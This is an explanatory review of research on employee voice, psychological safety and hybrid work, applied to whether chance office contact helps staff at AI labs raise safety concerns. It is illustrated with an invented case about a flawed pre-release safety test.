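# Does unplanned face-to-face contact help staff at AI labs speak up about safety under hybrid work?

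## What speaking up means, and how AI labs split work between office and home

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff are often the first people able to see that a model, a test or a release plan is unsafe. Many do hybrid work, with some days in an office and some at home. Workplace researchers use "voice" and "speaking up" to mean choosing to raise a problem, doubt or idea with someone who could act on it. Some think that unplanned conversations at a desk, in a corridor or over lunch make this easier. Tkalich, Smite and colleagues (2022), in *What happens to psychological safety when going remote?*, drew that conclusion from interviews at a Norwegian software company and advised teams to coordinate their office days. Nobody appears to have tested the idea inside an AI lab, so the evidence comes from software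 teams, office workers, laboratory experiments and accident inquiries.

In an invented case, a lab plans to release a new model on Thursday. On Tuesday evening, an engineer reading logs for another reason notices that the test of whether the model refuses to help with dangerous biology seems to have run with an extra filter that the released product will not have. If the engineer is right, the pass means very little. But the engineer joined four months ago, did not write the test and may be misreading the settings. The colleague who wrote the test works from home on Tuesdays. Everyone is tired. At real labs, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe development pushes that last for weeks and take more than 90 hours of work a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026).

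The engineer has to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell and how. Saying nothing is easy, because the engineer can assume somebody else has checked. Asking the person at the next desk takes little effort and leaves no written record. A private message to the test's author can seem more like criticism. A post in the release channel shows the doubt to dozens of people, some of them senior, and stays there even if the doubt turns out to be foolish.

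### Psychological safety, trust and silence

Psychological safety is the usual name for what might help the engineer. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". "Safe" here refers to the speaker's risk of looking incompetent, taking the blame for a delay or losing a promotion, not to the safety of an AI model.

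Edmondson measured the belief in 51 teams at one manufacturing company. Team members rated seven statements on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Two of the statements were "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues" and "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Agreement with some others, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", lowered the score. All seven concern the team, and none is about a director two levels up or a compliance office, so a team could score well while its members believed that the people above it punish bad news.

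Teams inside one organisation can also differ a great deal. In Edmondson's earlier study of hospital care teams, one nurse said that because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" An average for a whole AI lab could hide similar differences between its teams.

Trust is narrower than psychological safety, which includes trust but describes the climate of a whole team. Edmondson defined trust as expecting other people's future actions to favour one's interests, enough to be willing to be vulnerable to those actions. The engineer might trust the test's author completely and still expect a bad reception from the group. Edmondson also distinguished psychological safety from cohesiveness, because members of close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree with each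 other. A study showing that colleagues feel closer after office days therefore doesn't establish that objecting becomes easier.

Feeling safe to speak up is also different from doing it. Someone who feels safe may have no concern to raise, or may think that raising it would change nothing. Edmondson expected people to reveal errors if they thought the team would not reject them and could use the information. In her data, psychological safety was associated with learning behaviour, such as asking for help and talking about errors, but confidence in the team's abilities explained nothing more once she accounted for psychological safety. She surveyed teams at only one point in time, however, and acknowledged that the influence could run both ways, since a team becomes safer when a risky remark goes unpunished. She also thought that such beliefs about a team form over time and cannot form meaningfully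 among strangers in a laboratory, which could explain why an experiment with strangers finds no effect.

Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defined silence as withholding a suggestion or concern, so a person with nothing to report is not being silent. Someone can also be silent while speaking up about other things, as the engineer would be if she raised six small points at Tuesday's meeting and withheld a seventh. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found that voice and silence were only weakly related, although much research had treated them as opposites. The average correlation was -0.15, where -1 would mean perfect opposites, so how much someone speaks up accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much they hold back.

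Sherf and colleagues also found that voice is more closely related to perceived impact, the sense that speaking will change something, while silence is more closely related to a lack of psychological safety. They found the same pattern when they followed a panel of employees for six months. So if unplanned contact works by raising psychological safety, its effect should appear mainly in concerns that people stop withholding. Counting remarks in meetings could easily miss that effect. Withheld concerns are harder to count, because usually only the person withholding one knows it exists.

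### Ideas and warnings

*Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (Liang, Farh and Farh, 2012) splits voice into two kinds by content. Promotive voice means suggesting ways to do things better, such as a faster test. Prohibitive voice means raising concerns about practices, incidents or behaviour that harm the organisation, such as the engineer's doubt about the filter. Plainer names for the two are "ideas" and "warnings".

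Liang and colleagues surveyed 239 employees in two waves and asked supervisors how often each employee voiced ideas and warnings. A felt obligation to bring about improvement was the strongest predictor of later ideas, while psychological safety was the strongest predictor of later warnings. This suggests that office contact could help staff raise safety concerns, provided that it increases psychological safety. However, supervisors could report only what had reached them, so warnings shared only with coworkers would not have counted.

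Warnings probably depend more on psychological safety than ideas do, because they carry more risk. A warning implies that somebody did something wrong, and the listener may become defensive and overlook the good intention behind it. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviews 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up. In one study it covers, people felt prouder after offering ideas and more anxious after giving warnings. In another, people felt less depleted after offering ideas and more depleted after giving warnings. But a third study found that voicing a warning in a meeting brought some immediate relief. The review describes the research on warnings as sparser than the research on ideas and partly contradictory.

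It is often impossible to separate ideas from warnings in older research. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, a sequel to the 2014 review, traced a shift away from a widely used 1998 questionnaire that combined the two. Morrison also noted that the standard questionnaires do not cover reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud, a gap that matters more here. A concern that one's employer is about to break a published safety commitment is closer to that kind of report than to a suggestion about workflow. If a study finds that hybrid workers "voice less", or more, readers can therefore infer little about safety concerns until they know which questions the researchers asked.

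### A ladder of acts

"Speaking up" covers acts that differ enormously in what they cost the speaker. The ladder below sorts them, using the engineer's case.

| Act | What the engineer might do | Who hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a naive question | Ask whether the filter is meant to be on during the test | A colleague nearby |
| Admitting an error | Tell the team, "I approved these settings last week without reading them" | The team |
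| Criticising a colleague's work | Tell the test's author that the result does not support the release | The author, and anyone else in the conversation |
| Warning a manager | Say that Thursday's release rests on a faulty test | Someone who can delay the release or press for a delay |
| Using a formal channel | Report the matter to a compliance office, an anonymous line or a board committee | People outside the engineer's reporting line |
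| Going outside | Tell a regulator or a journalist | People the lab does not control |

The order is approximate. Admitting one's own error may well be more painful than criticising someone else's work, and a manager may be easier to approach than a prickly colleague. But further down the table, the listener generally has more power over the outcome, and the speaker finds it harder to take the remark back. Whistleblowing, here meaning reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, begins with the formal channel.

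Scholars disagree about which acts on this ladder count as voice. Nieberle and Fladerer include constructive remarks to anyone inside the organisation, colleagues included. Morrison counts only informal communication upwards, which excludes talking to a peer or calling a regulator. The engineer's question at the next desk therefore counts as voice in the first review but not in the second. Tkalich and colleagues looked mainly at acts near the top of the table, such as asking "stupid" questions, showing unfinished work and giving critical feedback to teammates. Their conclusion could be right about those acts without showing whether anyone would warn a director.

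### How much time labs expect in the office

Chance meetings require people to be in the same building, and the labs differ in how much office time they ask for. OpenAI asks for three days a week in its posting for a San Francisco job that may include safety and launch readiness (OpenAI's *Research Program Manager*). Anthropic expects all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time and says some roles may require more (Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Claude Code*, last updated 30 November 2026; Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Claude Experiences*).

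At least some jobs at xAI, which develops the Grok models, are fully in person. xAI's *Technical Recruiter* posting describes "an in-person role" in Palo Alto or New York City. A job board also lists xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Interpretability* (2026), a research post, as on-site in Palo Alto. That label may not mean fully in person, since Anthropic's Claude Code posting also has "On-Site" in its location field, but its text asks for a quarter of one's time in the office.

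These figures are expectations, and Anthropic's is explicitly a minimum, so they do not show how often people actually come in. If staff did exactly what the labs ask, two colleagues who each pick three days out of five would overlap on at least one, and if they chose at random they would share 1.8 days a week on average. Two colleagues who each come in 25% of the time, again at random, would share a day about once every three weeks, and they may never overlap. Picking days together as a team therefore matters a good deal more under a low minimum than under a high one.

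OpenAI and Anthropic differ in size, leadership, products and much else, so comparing their staff's candour would not show the effect of the office rule.

### Chat inside the office

People who share an office may still communicate mostly in writing. French-Owen (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, wrote that at the company "everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack", the workplace chat service. French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch the coding agent Codex, joined in May 2024, left about a year later and received roughly ten emails in that time. Senior executives regularly joined in on Slack. The company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, which French-Owen linked to its secrecy. Staff still worked in the office. The Codex team, about 17 people, built its product in seven weeks, and French-Owen recalls working until 11 or midnight and returning to the office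 at seven in the morning.

At such a company, the hypothetical engineer can write to people whom a new hire might never meet in a corridor. Writing also makes the doubt permanent and searchable, and the engineer may not have access to the channel where the decision is being made.

The growth French-Owen describes may matter as much as the chat. Headcount rose from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in a year, which put French-Owen in the top 30% by length of service. Most staff were newer, and few of them are likely to have seen their current colleagues react to a serious warning. If Edmondson is right that psychological safety builds up through shared experience, much of the company had not had time to develop it.

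French-Owen also describes a workplace where people start projects without asking permission and the best ideas tend to win. This account of how colleagues treat ideas doesn't show how they respond to a warning that would delay a launch. It is also one person's view from the product side in mid-2025, and French-Owen stresses that teams vary widely.

### The question in exact terms

The question "Does office contact help?" is too vague to answer unless it specifies a comparison. An engineer working from home still has Slack, video calls and the weekly team meeting, so the useful comparison is between the same person's office days and home days, with those tools available on both. An office day when the rest of the team is at home is a separate comparison, and so is a scheduled in-person meeting, where the contact is face to face but planned.

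Whether casual contact helps also depends on the kind of concern. Someone with a half-formed doubt about a filter may need to talk it over informally before they can write it down. That conversation is unnecessary for a documented breach of a safety commitment, and the person reporting it may prefer a channel that leaves a record. The evidence should be about raising warnings, because findings about sharing ideas may not apply.

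Who hears the concern also matters, because unplanned contact is mostly with whoever sits nearby, and those colleagues may have no power over the release. It could still help if a neighbour confirms the doubt and the engineer then goes to the manager, so a study would have to follow the concern past the first conversation. The full question is whether unplanned conversations make staff at AI labs more likely to get a safety concern to someone who can act on it in time.

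## Why unplanned contact might help or hinder speaking up

To get the release delayed, the engineer has to notice the problem with the filter, check it with a peer, find an occasion to raise it, judge the risk and whether raising it will do any good, and then get someone with power to listen. People skip steps or take them out of order, and they can give up at any point. Separating the steps is still useful because a chat by the coffee machine might help with one and hinder the next.

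### From noticing a problem to being heard

Unplanned contact could help staff notice a safety problem when two people each know half of it. An office adds little when one person can find the problem alone, as the engineer did when she found the filter by reading logs, which she could have done from home. But suppose a colleague mentions over lunch that the released product will ship without the filter. She can now see why the odd line in the log matters. Nobody would have thought to message her about it, because nobody knew she needed to know. A busy team channel can also give her this information, provided that someone posts it and she reads it.

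Office contact looks most likely to help by letting staff check a concern with a peer. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) asked 117 managers and professionals to describe times they had spoken up to a boss, to another manager and to a coworker. In 52% of the conversations with coworkers, the speaker was checking whether a concern or idea had merit or trying to win support for it. Where the researchers could work out the order of events, 46% of the issues that people took to a boss had already come up with someone else. A coworker heard first in 89% of those cases, or about 41% of all the issues taken to a boss. But these are recollections of times when people did speak, so they leave out concerns that people dropped after talking to a coworker.

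To check by message instead, the engineer would have to decide that her doubt is worth a message, choose who gets it and put a hunch into words that the recipient can forward. A call leaves no text, but she can't see whether she is interrupting.

Unplanned contact might make it easier to raise a concern, because people who meet in a corridor don't need a reason to start talking. Online, someone has to start the conversation on purpose, and in a video meeting the whole team is listening. The difference is probably small for friends who message each other all day and larger for someone who joined a few months ago. But people can send messages at any hour, and a message or call is the only way to reach a colleague who is at home in the evening.

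*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate, starting with interviews at a large corporation. People take these beliefs for granted and seldom test them. The researchers developed survey measures for five of the beliefs, and these measures helped explain silence at work even after accounting for other known causes. The table applies these five beliefs to the engineer.

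| Unspoken rule | How it could stop the engineer | What a private word in person could change |
|---|---|---|
| People who built something take offence when others want to change it | The test's author will feel attacked | She can put it as a question and watch the reaction |
| Don't speak without solid data or a solution | She can't yet prove that the filter was on | A neighbour may put up with a half-formed doubt |
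| Don't go over the boss's head | Directors read the release channel | She can catch her manager alone, if the manager is in |
| Don't embarrass the boss in public | Her manager has already told the team that the test passed | The manager gets time to prepare an answer |
| Pointing out problems harms careers | She could become known as the person who delayed a launch | Very little, since the same people still write her evaluation |

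Much of this silence may come from a sense that speaking up is inappropriate, rather than from fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's remark that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". A new hire who sees colleagues ask blunt questions at their desks could learn that such questions are normal, which would be hard to teach through a written policy. The researchers were studying silence towards someone with power "in a face-to-face context", according to the definition quoted in Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as "voice"*, so how the rules work in a chat channel is a guess. The two rules about bosses might well have more force there, because the boss's own superiors may be reading.

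Sherf and colleagues linked voice to perceived impact, the belief that speaking up can change something, and silence to a lack of psychological safety. They explained the difference with two motivational systems, one that drives people towards things they want and one that holds them back from harm. On this view, a chance meeting could affect speaking up in two separate ways. A friendly reception might make an engineer less afraid to raise a concern, while hearing that someone's objection got a test rerun last month might give her more reason to raise it. An office day could easily do only one of these, leaving her comfortable with her colleagues but quite sure that speaking up won't change the launch date.

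Someone who expects nothing to change can also leave. In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers or members who are unhappy with an organisation can go elsewhere (exit) or complain (voice). Hirschman assumed that exit is usually easy, whereas voice takes time and effort and may bring reprisals. Loyalty makes people more reluctant to leave and so more likely to complain. In a passage reprinted as Hirschman (1994), voice is "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members go. If the people who care most about safety quit a lab, it loses the warnings they would have given. Friendships at the office could lead some of them to stay and speak up. The theory fits employees less well than customers, because an employee who leaves gives up a salary. It also gives no reason to think that loyalty has to come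 from chance meetings.

People usually speak up about things they can't fix alone, so the result depends on the listener. *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022) starts from this idea and studies sales staff at a US insurance company, then a sample of employees from several industries. When employees spoke to bosses with the authority and resources to act, the implementation of ideas and later sales performance rose by 12% to 15%, according to INFORMS's *Speaking Up and Getting Results*. Unplanned contact is mostly with coworkers, who can usually do less about the problem. In the episodes Detert and colleagues collected, speakers seemed to think a coworker could resolve the issue in only 21% of cases and could influence others in 2%.

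The same researchers surveyed 93 branches of nine North American credit unions and had senior executives rate each branch about a year later. Branches where more staff spoke up to the manager got better ratings, but those where more staff spoke up to each other got worse ones, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the manager's past performance and staff satisfaction. Talk among coworkers may not have caused the poor ratings, because people may turn to each other when the manager doesn't listen. The survey asked about ideas for attracting business or improving service, which are quite different from a warning about a faulty test. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that more talk in the office means more problems solved. The engineer still has to reach somebody who can stop the release, whether in the lift or by message.

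### Distance as a general explanation

Rea Prouska, a professor at Hult International Business School, offers a broader account of why hybrid workers might speak up less. The People Space's *Why hybrid work is silencing employee voice* describes five forms of distance. Psychological distance lowers trust. Temporal distance keeps people who work different hours out of live discussion. Technological distance arises when staff use different tools or aren't equally skilled with them. Structural distance makes it harder to learn a workplace's norms and be visible to managers. What Prouska calls social-symbolic distance is the loss of informal networks and shared cues about how things are done.

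That fifth form is the most closely connected to chance meetings. Prouska argues that people use informal networks to rehearse what they want to say, so without them the message is less polished and a bad outcome is more likely. This fits the habit of trying things out on a coworker first. The other four forms don't depend on chance. A lab could reduce temporal distance by agreeing on hours when everyone is online, and technological distance by training people to use the same tools. Prouska recommends scheduled informal conversations, regular office days and periodic team gatherings, all of which somebody has to plan. The list is a framework for thinking about hybrid work and doesn't include measurements of how much silence each distance causes.

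### How the same contact could keep people quiet

Colleagues can also teach each other that speaking up is pointless. Earlier work had mostly asked why individual employees do or don't speak, but Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational silence* (2000) treated silence as something that spreads through a whole organisation. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, traces it to managers who fear bad news and staff who conclude together that speaking up is dangerous or futile. In their example, an employee dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Coworkers connect the two events, which may be unrelated, and as the story spreads, staff come to believe that dissenters don't get promoted.

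Morrison and Milliken expected staff to be more likely to form a shared belief that speaking up is futile or risky where they have more contact, resemble each other and depend on each other's work. A team at an AI lab could fit that description in the weeks before a launch. Their argument is theoretical, and it also applies to the belief that speaking up is welcome. If people saw a manager thank somebody for delaying a release, they would spread that story in the same conversations. So contact may strengthen whatever a team already believes about speaking up.

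There is some evidence that teams come to share such beliefs. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, using statements based on Detert and Edmondson's five rules. Team membership accounted for about 23% of the variation in how strongly people held the rules. Teams that held them more strongly also reported more silence, out of both fear and resignation, while teams with more open managers held them less strongly. The researchers suggest that teammates converge because they see the same events and discuss them, for example at lunch. But they couldn't follow teams over time, so they couldn't rule out that like-minded people had joined the same teams or that those who disagreed had left. Detert and Edmondson traced the rules to parents, teachers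 and coaches. If they are right, conversations at work would do less to strengthen or weaken the rules.

If the engineer eats with the test's author twice a week and likes him, it is easier to ask him about the filter. But if the author brushes the question off, loyalty may make it harder for the engineer to go to the author's manager. A friendly chat can also take the place of a report. A bank teller in the credit-union study described speaking to a friend at work as "mostly a way for me to vent my frustration". After venting, a person may feel less need to do anything else.

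Unplanned contact can create the pressure to conform that Edmondson warns about in close-knit groups. If five colleagues at lunch all treat a test as sound, a newcomer who doubts it will probably drop her doubt. Often she should, because they know more than she does. But if all five are relying on the word of the person who wrote the test, her doubt was the only independent check, and she would have held on to it longer if she had been working at home.

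People in an open office don't choose who overhears them. If an engineer asks her neighbour about a safety concern, a manager two desks away might hear before the engineer has decided whether she believes it. That would break the rule that the boss should hear concerns first, in private. If she sends a private message instead, she can choose who receives it, at least until someone forwards it.

Unplanned contact might hinder speaking up through the bystander effect, in which people feel less responsible for acting when others could act. Office talk can quickly spread a doubt about the filter to half the team, and each person may then assume that someone else has told the manager. An engineer who finds the fault alone at home has less reason to assume this.

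**Writing can protect staff and leave a record.** Accounts of hybrid work usually treat written channels as a problem, and Prouska notes that lasting records can make speaking up feel riskier and public posts can make managers defensive. But Prouska also notes that people can edit a post, sometimes send it anonymously and gather visible support for it. The engineer could attach the log, check her wording and answer the obvious objections in advance, which would satisfy the rule about solid data. Unlike a remark in a corridor, a dated message would also settle any later question about who knew about the filter and when. Experiments can test whether people find bad news easier to write than to say.

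### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the argument. In the first example, the engineer has a 10% chance of raising her doubt each time she finds herself beside a suitable colleague. Over ten such occasions, her chance of staying silent every time is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so her chance of speaking at least once is about 65%. Over four occasions, her chance of speaking at least once is 1 - 0.9^4, or about 34%. If office days bring ten occasions and home days four, the extra occasions alone nearly double her chance of speaking.

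This assumes that her silence on Monday doesn't help predict what she will do on Tuesday, which is unrealistic. Suppose half of all engineers would never raise such a doubt and the other half have a 20% chance each time. The average is still 10%, but ten occasions now give 45% and four give 30%, so the extra occasions add much less. In the extreme case, one engineer in ten speaks at the first opportunity and the rest never do, so the figure is 10% however often people meet. One sharp reply can also bring the next chance close to zero. The comparison also fails if the engineer replaces the missing conversations with messages. And 65% is only her chance of telling somebody, who may well be unable to do anything about it.

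The same formula applies to the bystander problem. An engineer who believes that only she knows about a fault might have a 60% chance of reporting it. If five people know, and each one's chance falls to 10% because the others know too, the chance that anyone reports it is 1 - 0.9^5 = 41%, which is lower than when the engineer thought only she knew.

In the second example, two colleagues who choose their office days independently share 1.8 days a week under a three-day rule (0.6 x 0.6 x 5) and about 0.3 days at 25% attendance (0.25 x 0.25 x 5). If the whole team agrees to come in on the same days, they share 3 days under the three-day rule, about 1.7 times as many, and 1.25 days at 25% attendance, four times as many. Coordinating makes a bigger difference when the engineer needs two people at once, say the test's author and her manager. With independent choices, all three would share about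 one day a week under the three-day rule and one day in 13 weeks at 25% attendance.

The assumption that people choose their office days independently fails here as well. If everybody prefers Tuesdays, people overlap more than the formula predicts, and if some come in on Fridays because the office is quiet, they overlap less. The formula also leaves out how coordinating days within teams can reduce contact between them. If two teams have 25% attendance and one picks Tuesdays while the other picks Thursdays, they would hardly ever meet, which is bad if one team builds the model and the other tests it. Two people who come in on the same day can also work on different floors and never speak.

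Urgency matters more than any of this in the engineer's case, because she finds the problem on Tuesday evening and the release is on Thursday. If attendance is independent from day to day, the chance that she and the test's author are both in on at least one of Wednesday and Thursday is 59% under the three-day pattern and 12% at 25% attendance. Chance meetings are too unreliable for a warning with a two-day deadline. They are more likely to help with doubts that build up over weeks.

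### What each account predicts

The theory that unplanned contact helps staff speak up and the theory that it hinders them both predict more conversation at the office, so we can't tell which is right by counting conversations. They differ on the points below.

| What a researcher could compare | If contact helps | If contact hinders |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's office days and home days | People withhold fewer warnings on office days | They withhold as many, or more |
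| What follows a chat with a peer | More concerns go on to a manager | More concerns end in venting or reassurance |
| Faults in a friend's work and in a stranger's | People report a friend's faults at least as readily | People go easy on friends |
| Office days with the manager nearby and without | More warnings reach the manager when the manager is in | Staff ask fewer questions aloud and send more private messages |
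| Faults that one person knows about and faults that many do | Widely known faults reach a manager sooner | They take longer, because everyone waits |
| Teams where a manager recently punished a warning | Frequent contact still reduces silence | The teams with the most contact become the quietest |

Both accounts could be right about different concerns. A study that lumped half-formed doubts together with documented breaches could average the two effects away.

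None of these comparisons isolates the effect of contact being unplanned. To do that, a researcher would have to compare unplanned face-to-face conversations with scheduled ones. If people raise as many warnings in a weekly in-person one-to-one with their manager as they do in chance conversations, then the benefit comes from being face to face, and a lab could get it by scheduling in-person meetings.

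## Experiments on meeting in person, writing and working from home

Nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing how many warnings people give in chance and scheduled conversations. But researchers have randomly assigned people to talk in person, phone or write, and employees to work partly from home. Random assignment matters because people normally choose for themselves. If nervous engineers prefer to write, comparing engineers who write with engineers who talk mixes up the effect of writing with the effect of nerves. Assigning them at random should make the two groups alike on average in everything else.

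Most of the experiments on candour date from the 1980s and 1990s, when many people were new to email. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare how readily people give a warning, disagree or report an error by video, by chat and in person.

### Bad news in person, by phone and by email

People often delay or soften bad news, a habit that researchers call the mum effect. Sussman and Sproull (1999), in *Straight Talk*, tested whether people soften bad news less in writing. Their 117 participants were all undergraduates at Boston University, according to INFORMS's *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (1999). Each had to give another student, who was secretly working with the researchers, feedback on a résumé that the student had supposedly sent to the campus careers centre. Participants received the marked-up résumé and a list of points, which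 they passed on in person, by phone or by email.

Participants who wrote distorted the negative points less than those who spoke, and they felt more comfortable doing it. The medium made no difference for positive points. Participants on the phone softened the bad news about as much as participants in the room. People on the phone can't see the listener's face but can still hear the voice, so they may soften what they say because they hear the reaction as it happens. If so, an engineer who calls the test's author from home will soften her criticism as much as she would at his desk, and she would be blunter in a written message.

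On the ladder of acts, this is a mild case of criticising a colleague's work. But participants had to pass on somebody else's criticisms and could not stay silent. The experiment therefore shows how much people soften a criticism they have to deliver, whereas the engineer first has to decide whether to raise hers. The listener also had no power over the speaker. Sussman and Sproull suggested that email could help subordinates, who are often the first to learn of bad news, report it to superiors, but they didn't test this.

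Rapport doesn't seem to explain the extra honesty. Participants' sense of their relationship with the student helped explain why email left them more satisfied, but not why they distorted less.

Written bad news may be easier to dismiss. Sussman and Sproull pointed out that people take news delivered in person to be important and the messenger to care, so they might discount an email or take offence at it. They thought this could change as electronic communication spread, and it probably has at companies where staff mostly communicate on Slack. A franker message also isn't necessarily clearer. In the *Seeing through the screen* experiment, one member of each pair judged an essay the other had written and gave feedback in person or by email. Neither medium was clearly better at conveying what the judge really thought.

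### Who talks when a group types

In *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984) report three experiments they ran with Vitaly Dubrovsky. In the first, groups of three students had to agree on an answer to a dilemma about taking a risk. Each group did this once face to face, once typing under their own names and once typing anonymously.

The members took more equal shares of the discussion when they typed than when they met face to face, though one person still tended to dominate somewhat. Members who were typing also swore at and insulted each other more. They took longer to agree, and typing speed didn't account for the whole delay. The other two experiments produced similar results with software that made people take turns and with email. It made little difference whether the members were friends or how much experience they had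 with the network.

Kiesler and colleagues offered several explanations but couldn't choose between them. Without nods and frowns, people may not have known when they had made their point. A dominant member may have had fewer ways to control the discussion. Or people may have focused on the text and forgotten the person reading it. Which explanation is right matters for hybrid work because people on a video call can see each other nod and frown. If the lack of these cues made people blunter, they should be nearly as polite in a video meeting as in a room together.

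None of the groups had a fault to report. The experiments measured who took part in a discussion and how rude they were, which is closest to the upper rungs of the ladder, where people question and disagree with their peers. More equal participation also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Kiesler and colleagues later had business managers and university administrators make risky decisions by computer, and their preliminary analysis showed that the managers were worse at covering all the issues.

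The same paper describes a case outside the laboratory that is more like staff warning their managers. After IBM linked its offices through an internal message system called VNET, organised complaints about management practices appeared on it under the name GRIPENET. The complaints were unlike IBM's usual culture, so writing may have let staff tell their bosses things they wouldn't have said in a meeting. But there was no comparison group, and the system also let people with the same complaint find each other.

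Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991) looked at power more directly in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, using groups of one high-status member and three low-status ones. Face to face, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a particular choice. The first person to back an option had more influence than people who did so later. The differences between high- and low-status members were pronounced only when the high-status member had expertise relevant to the decision. When the same groups made similar decisions by email, participation was more equal, and low-status members shared the role of first advocate.

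In a release meeting, the engineer may have to contradict a director who has already said that the model looks ready. In a written thread, she could post her doubt before the director has read anything. That would be an advantage for a new hire, but the experiment shows only that low-status members argued for options earlier, not that they disclosed something awkward.

Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1993), in *Participation Equality and Influence*, didn't find this levelling in three-person groups, though they had expected low-status members to participate more equally and have more influence when the groups communicated by computer. They concluded that people had used what they knew about each other's status to form impressions, even without seeing each other. This situation seems closer to life at an AI lab, where staff know which people in a Slack channel are executives.

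### Criticism without names

Anonymous writing hides people's names as well as their faces. In the 1990s, some organisations held electronic meetings in which people typed comments into a shared program. Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, compared groups that used such a program with and without their names attached. Anonymous members made more comments, and these were more critical and probing. They were also more likely to build on other people's ideas, so they weren't simply being hostile.

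A related experiment, *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, planted a member in each group who typed either supportive or critical remarks. Anonymous groups with a critical planted member produced the most comments and the most original solutions, though the average solution was no better. Groups that used names and had a supportive planted member were the most satisfied, so people can evidently enjoy a discussion more while producing less criticism and fewer ideas.

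Both experiments used brainstorming, so their results apply far more to sharing ideas than to giving warnings. The critical comments resemble criticism of a colleague's work, but they were about suggestions typed moments earlier, while a colleague at an AI lab may have spent months on the test being criticised. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only three people can read a log, an anonymous message about it probably came from one of them.

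*The Eyes Have It* (McLeod, Baron and colleagues, 1997) compared groups that met face to face with groups that communicated by computer, either anonymously or by name. Minority opinions were easier to express by computer but had less influence than they did face to face. These results challenged the theory that such software improves decisions by helping people express minority opinions. The engineer is likely to be alone in doubting the filter. She might find it easier to type her doubt than to say it in person, but harder to get anyone to take it seriously.

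### Requests in person and by email

The most striking evidence for meeting in person comes from two experiments on requests, which *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016) ran with university students. In the first, 45 students each asked ten strangers, either in person on campus or by email, to fill in a questionnaire. In the second, 60 students each had seven people to ask, all of whom had signed up or agreed to do a short questionnaire for a dollar. The students asked them to proofread a document as well, without pay. In both experiments, the students predicted beforehand how many people would agree. The table gives the averages.

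| Request | Expected in person | Agreed in person | Expected by email | Agreed by email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a questionnaire (out of 10) | 5.1 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Proofread a document for free (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

In the first experiment, people were 34 times as likely to agree in person as by email. The students had expected about the same success either way, so they underestimated how many people would agree in person and overestimated how many would agree by email. In the second experiment, people trusted the student more in person, which the students hadn't foreseen. Roghanizad and Bohns concluded that people who ask by email know their own intentions are good and forget that a stranger can't tell.

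The exact figures shouldn't be applied to colleagues. In the first experiment, some strangers may never have opened the emails, so the gap may reflect ignored messages as well as refusals. In the second, only 44 of the 210 people emailed completed the paid questionnaire. The researchers drew repeatedly from those 44 to build a simulated group of 210, and report that the raw data led to the same conclusions. A university technician also sent the second experiment's emails in one batch, whereas the students in the other group asked people themselves.

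Filling in a questionnaire is also a much smaller favour than acting on a warning. The closest act on the ladder is a small request, such as asking a neighbour to look at a log. People in the second experiment said they would feel more uncomfortable refusing face to face. A manager who feels that discomfort in a corridor might promise to look into the test and then do nothing, and an experiment on immediate favours wouldn't detect that.

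A follow-up by the same researchers suggests that a call is a reasonable second best. Toronto Metropolitan University's summary describes two experiments with actual requests and two with imagined ones. People again underestimated the advantage of asking in person over every other medium, and of richer media over email. Catt (2021), in *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom*, gives the researchers' advice to use video or the phone when a meeting isn't possible. So the engineer's call from home may be more persuasive than her message, but Sussman and Sproull's results suggest it may also be less frank.

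A rough calculation shows how these two effects could trade off. Suppose the engineer has a 40% chance of stating the problem plainly if she talks to her manager, and that the manager agrees as often as people did to the proofreading request, 78% of the time in person and 35% by email. Talking then gives her a 31% chance of stating the problem and getting agreement. To match that by email, she would need an 89% chance of stating it plainly. But if her manager is 80% as responsive to messages as to visits, she would need only a 50% chance. The best medium depends heavily on how her manager responds to messages, which experiments with strangers can't measure. She could also talk first and send the log afterwards, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

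### Strangers and colleagues

In most of the laboratory experiments, people came together only for a short task. *Relational Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication* reports that some earlier studies found written communication cold and hostile, others found it warm, and others found that relationships adjusted gradually. The findings may differ because researchers gave groups different amounts of time to develop. An engineer who has exchanged messages with the test's author every day for a year is in a very different position from a student in an experiment who is typing to somebody she met that morning.

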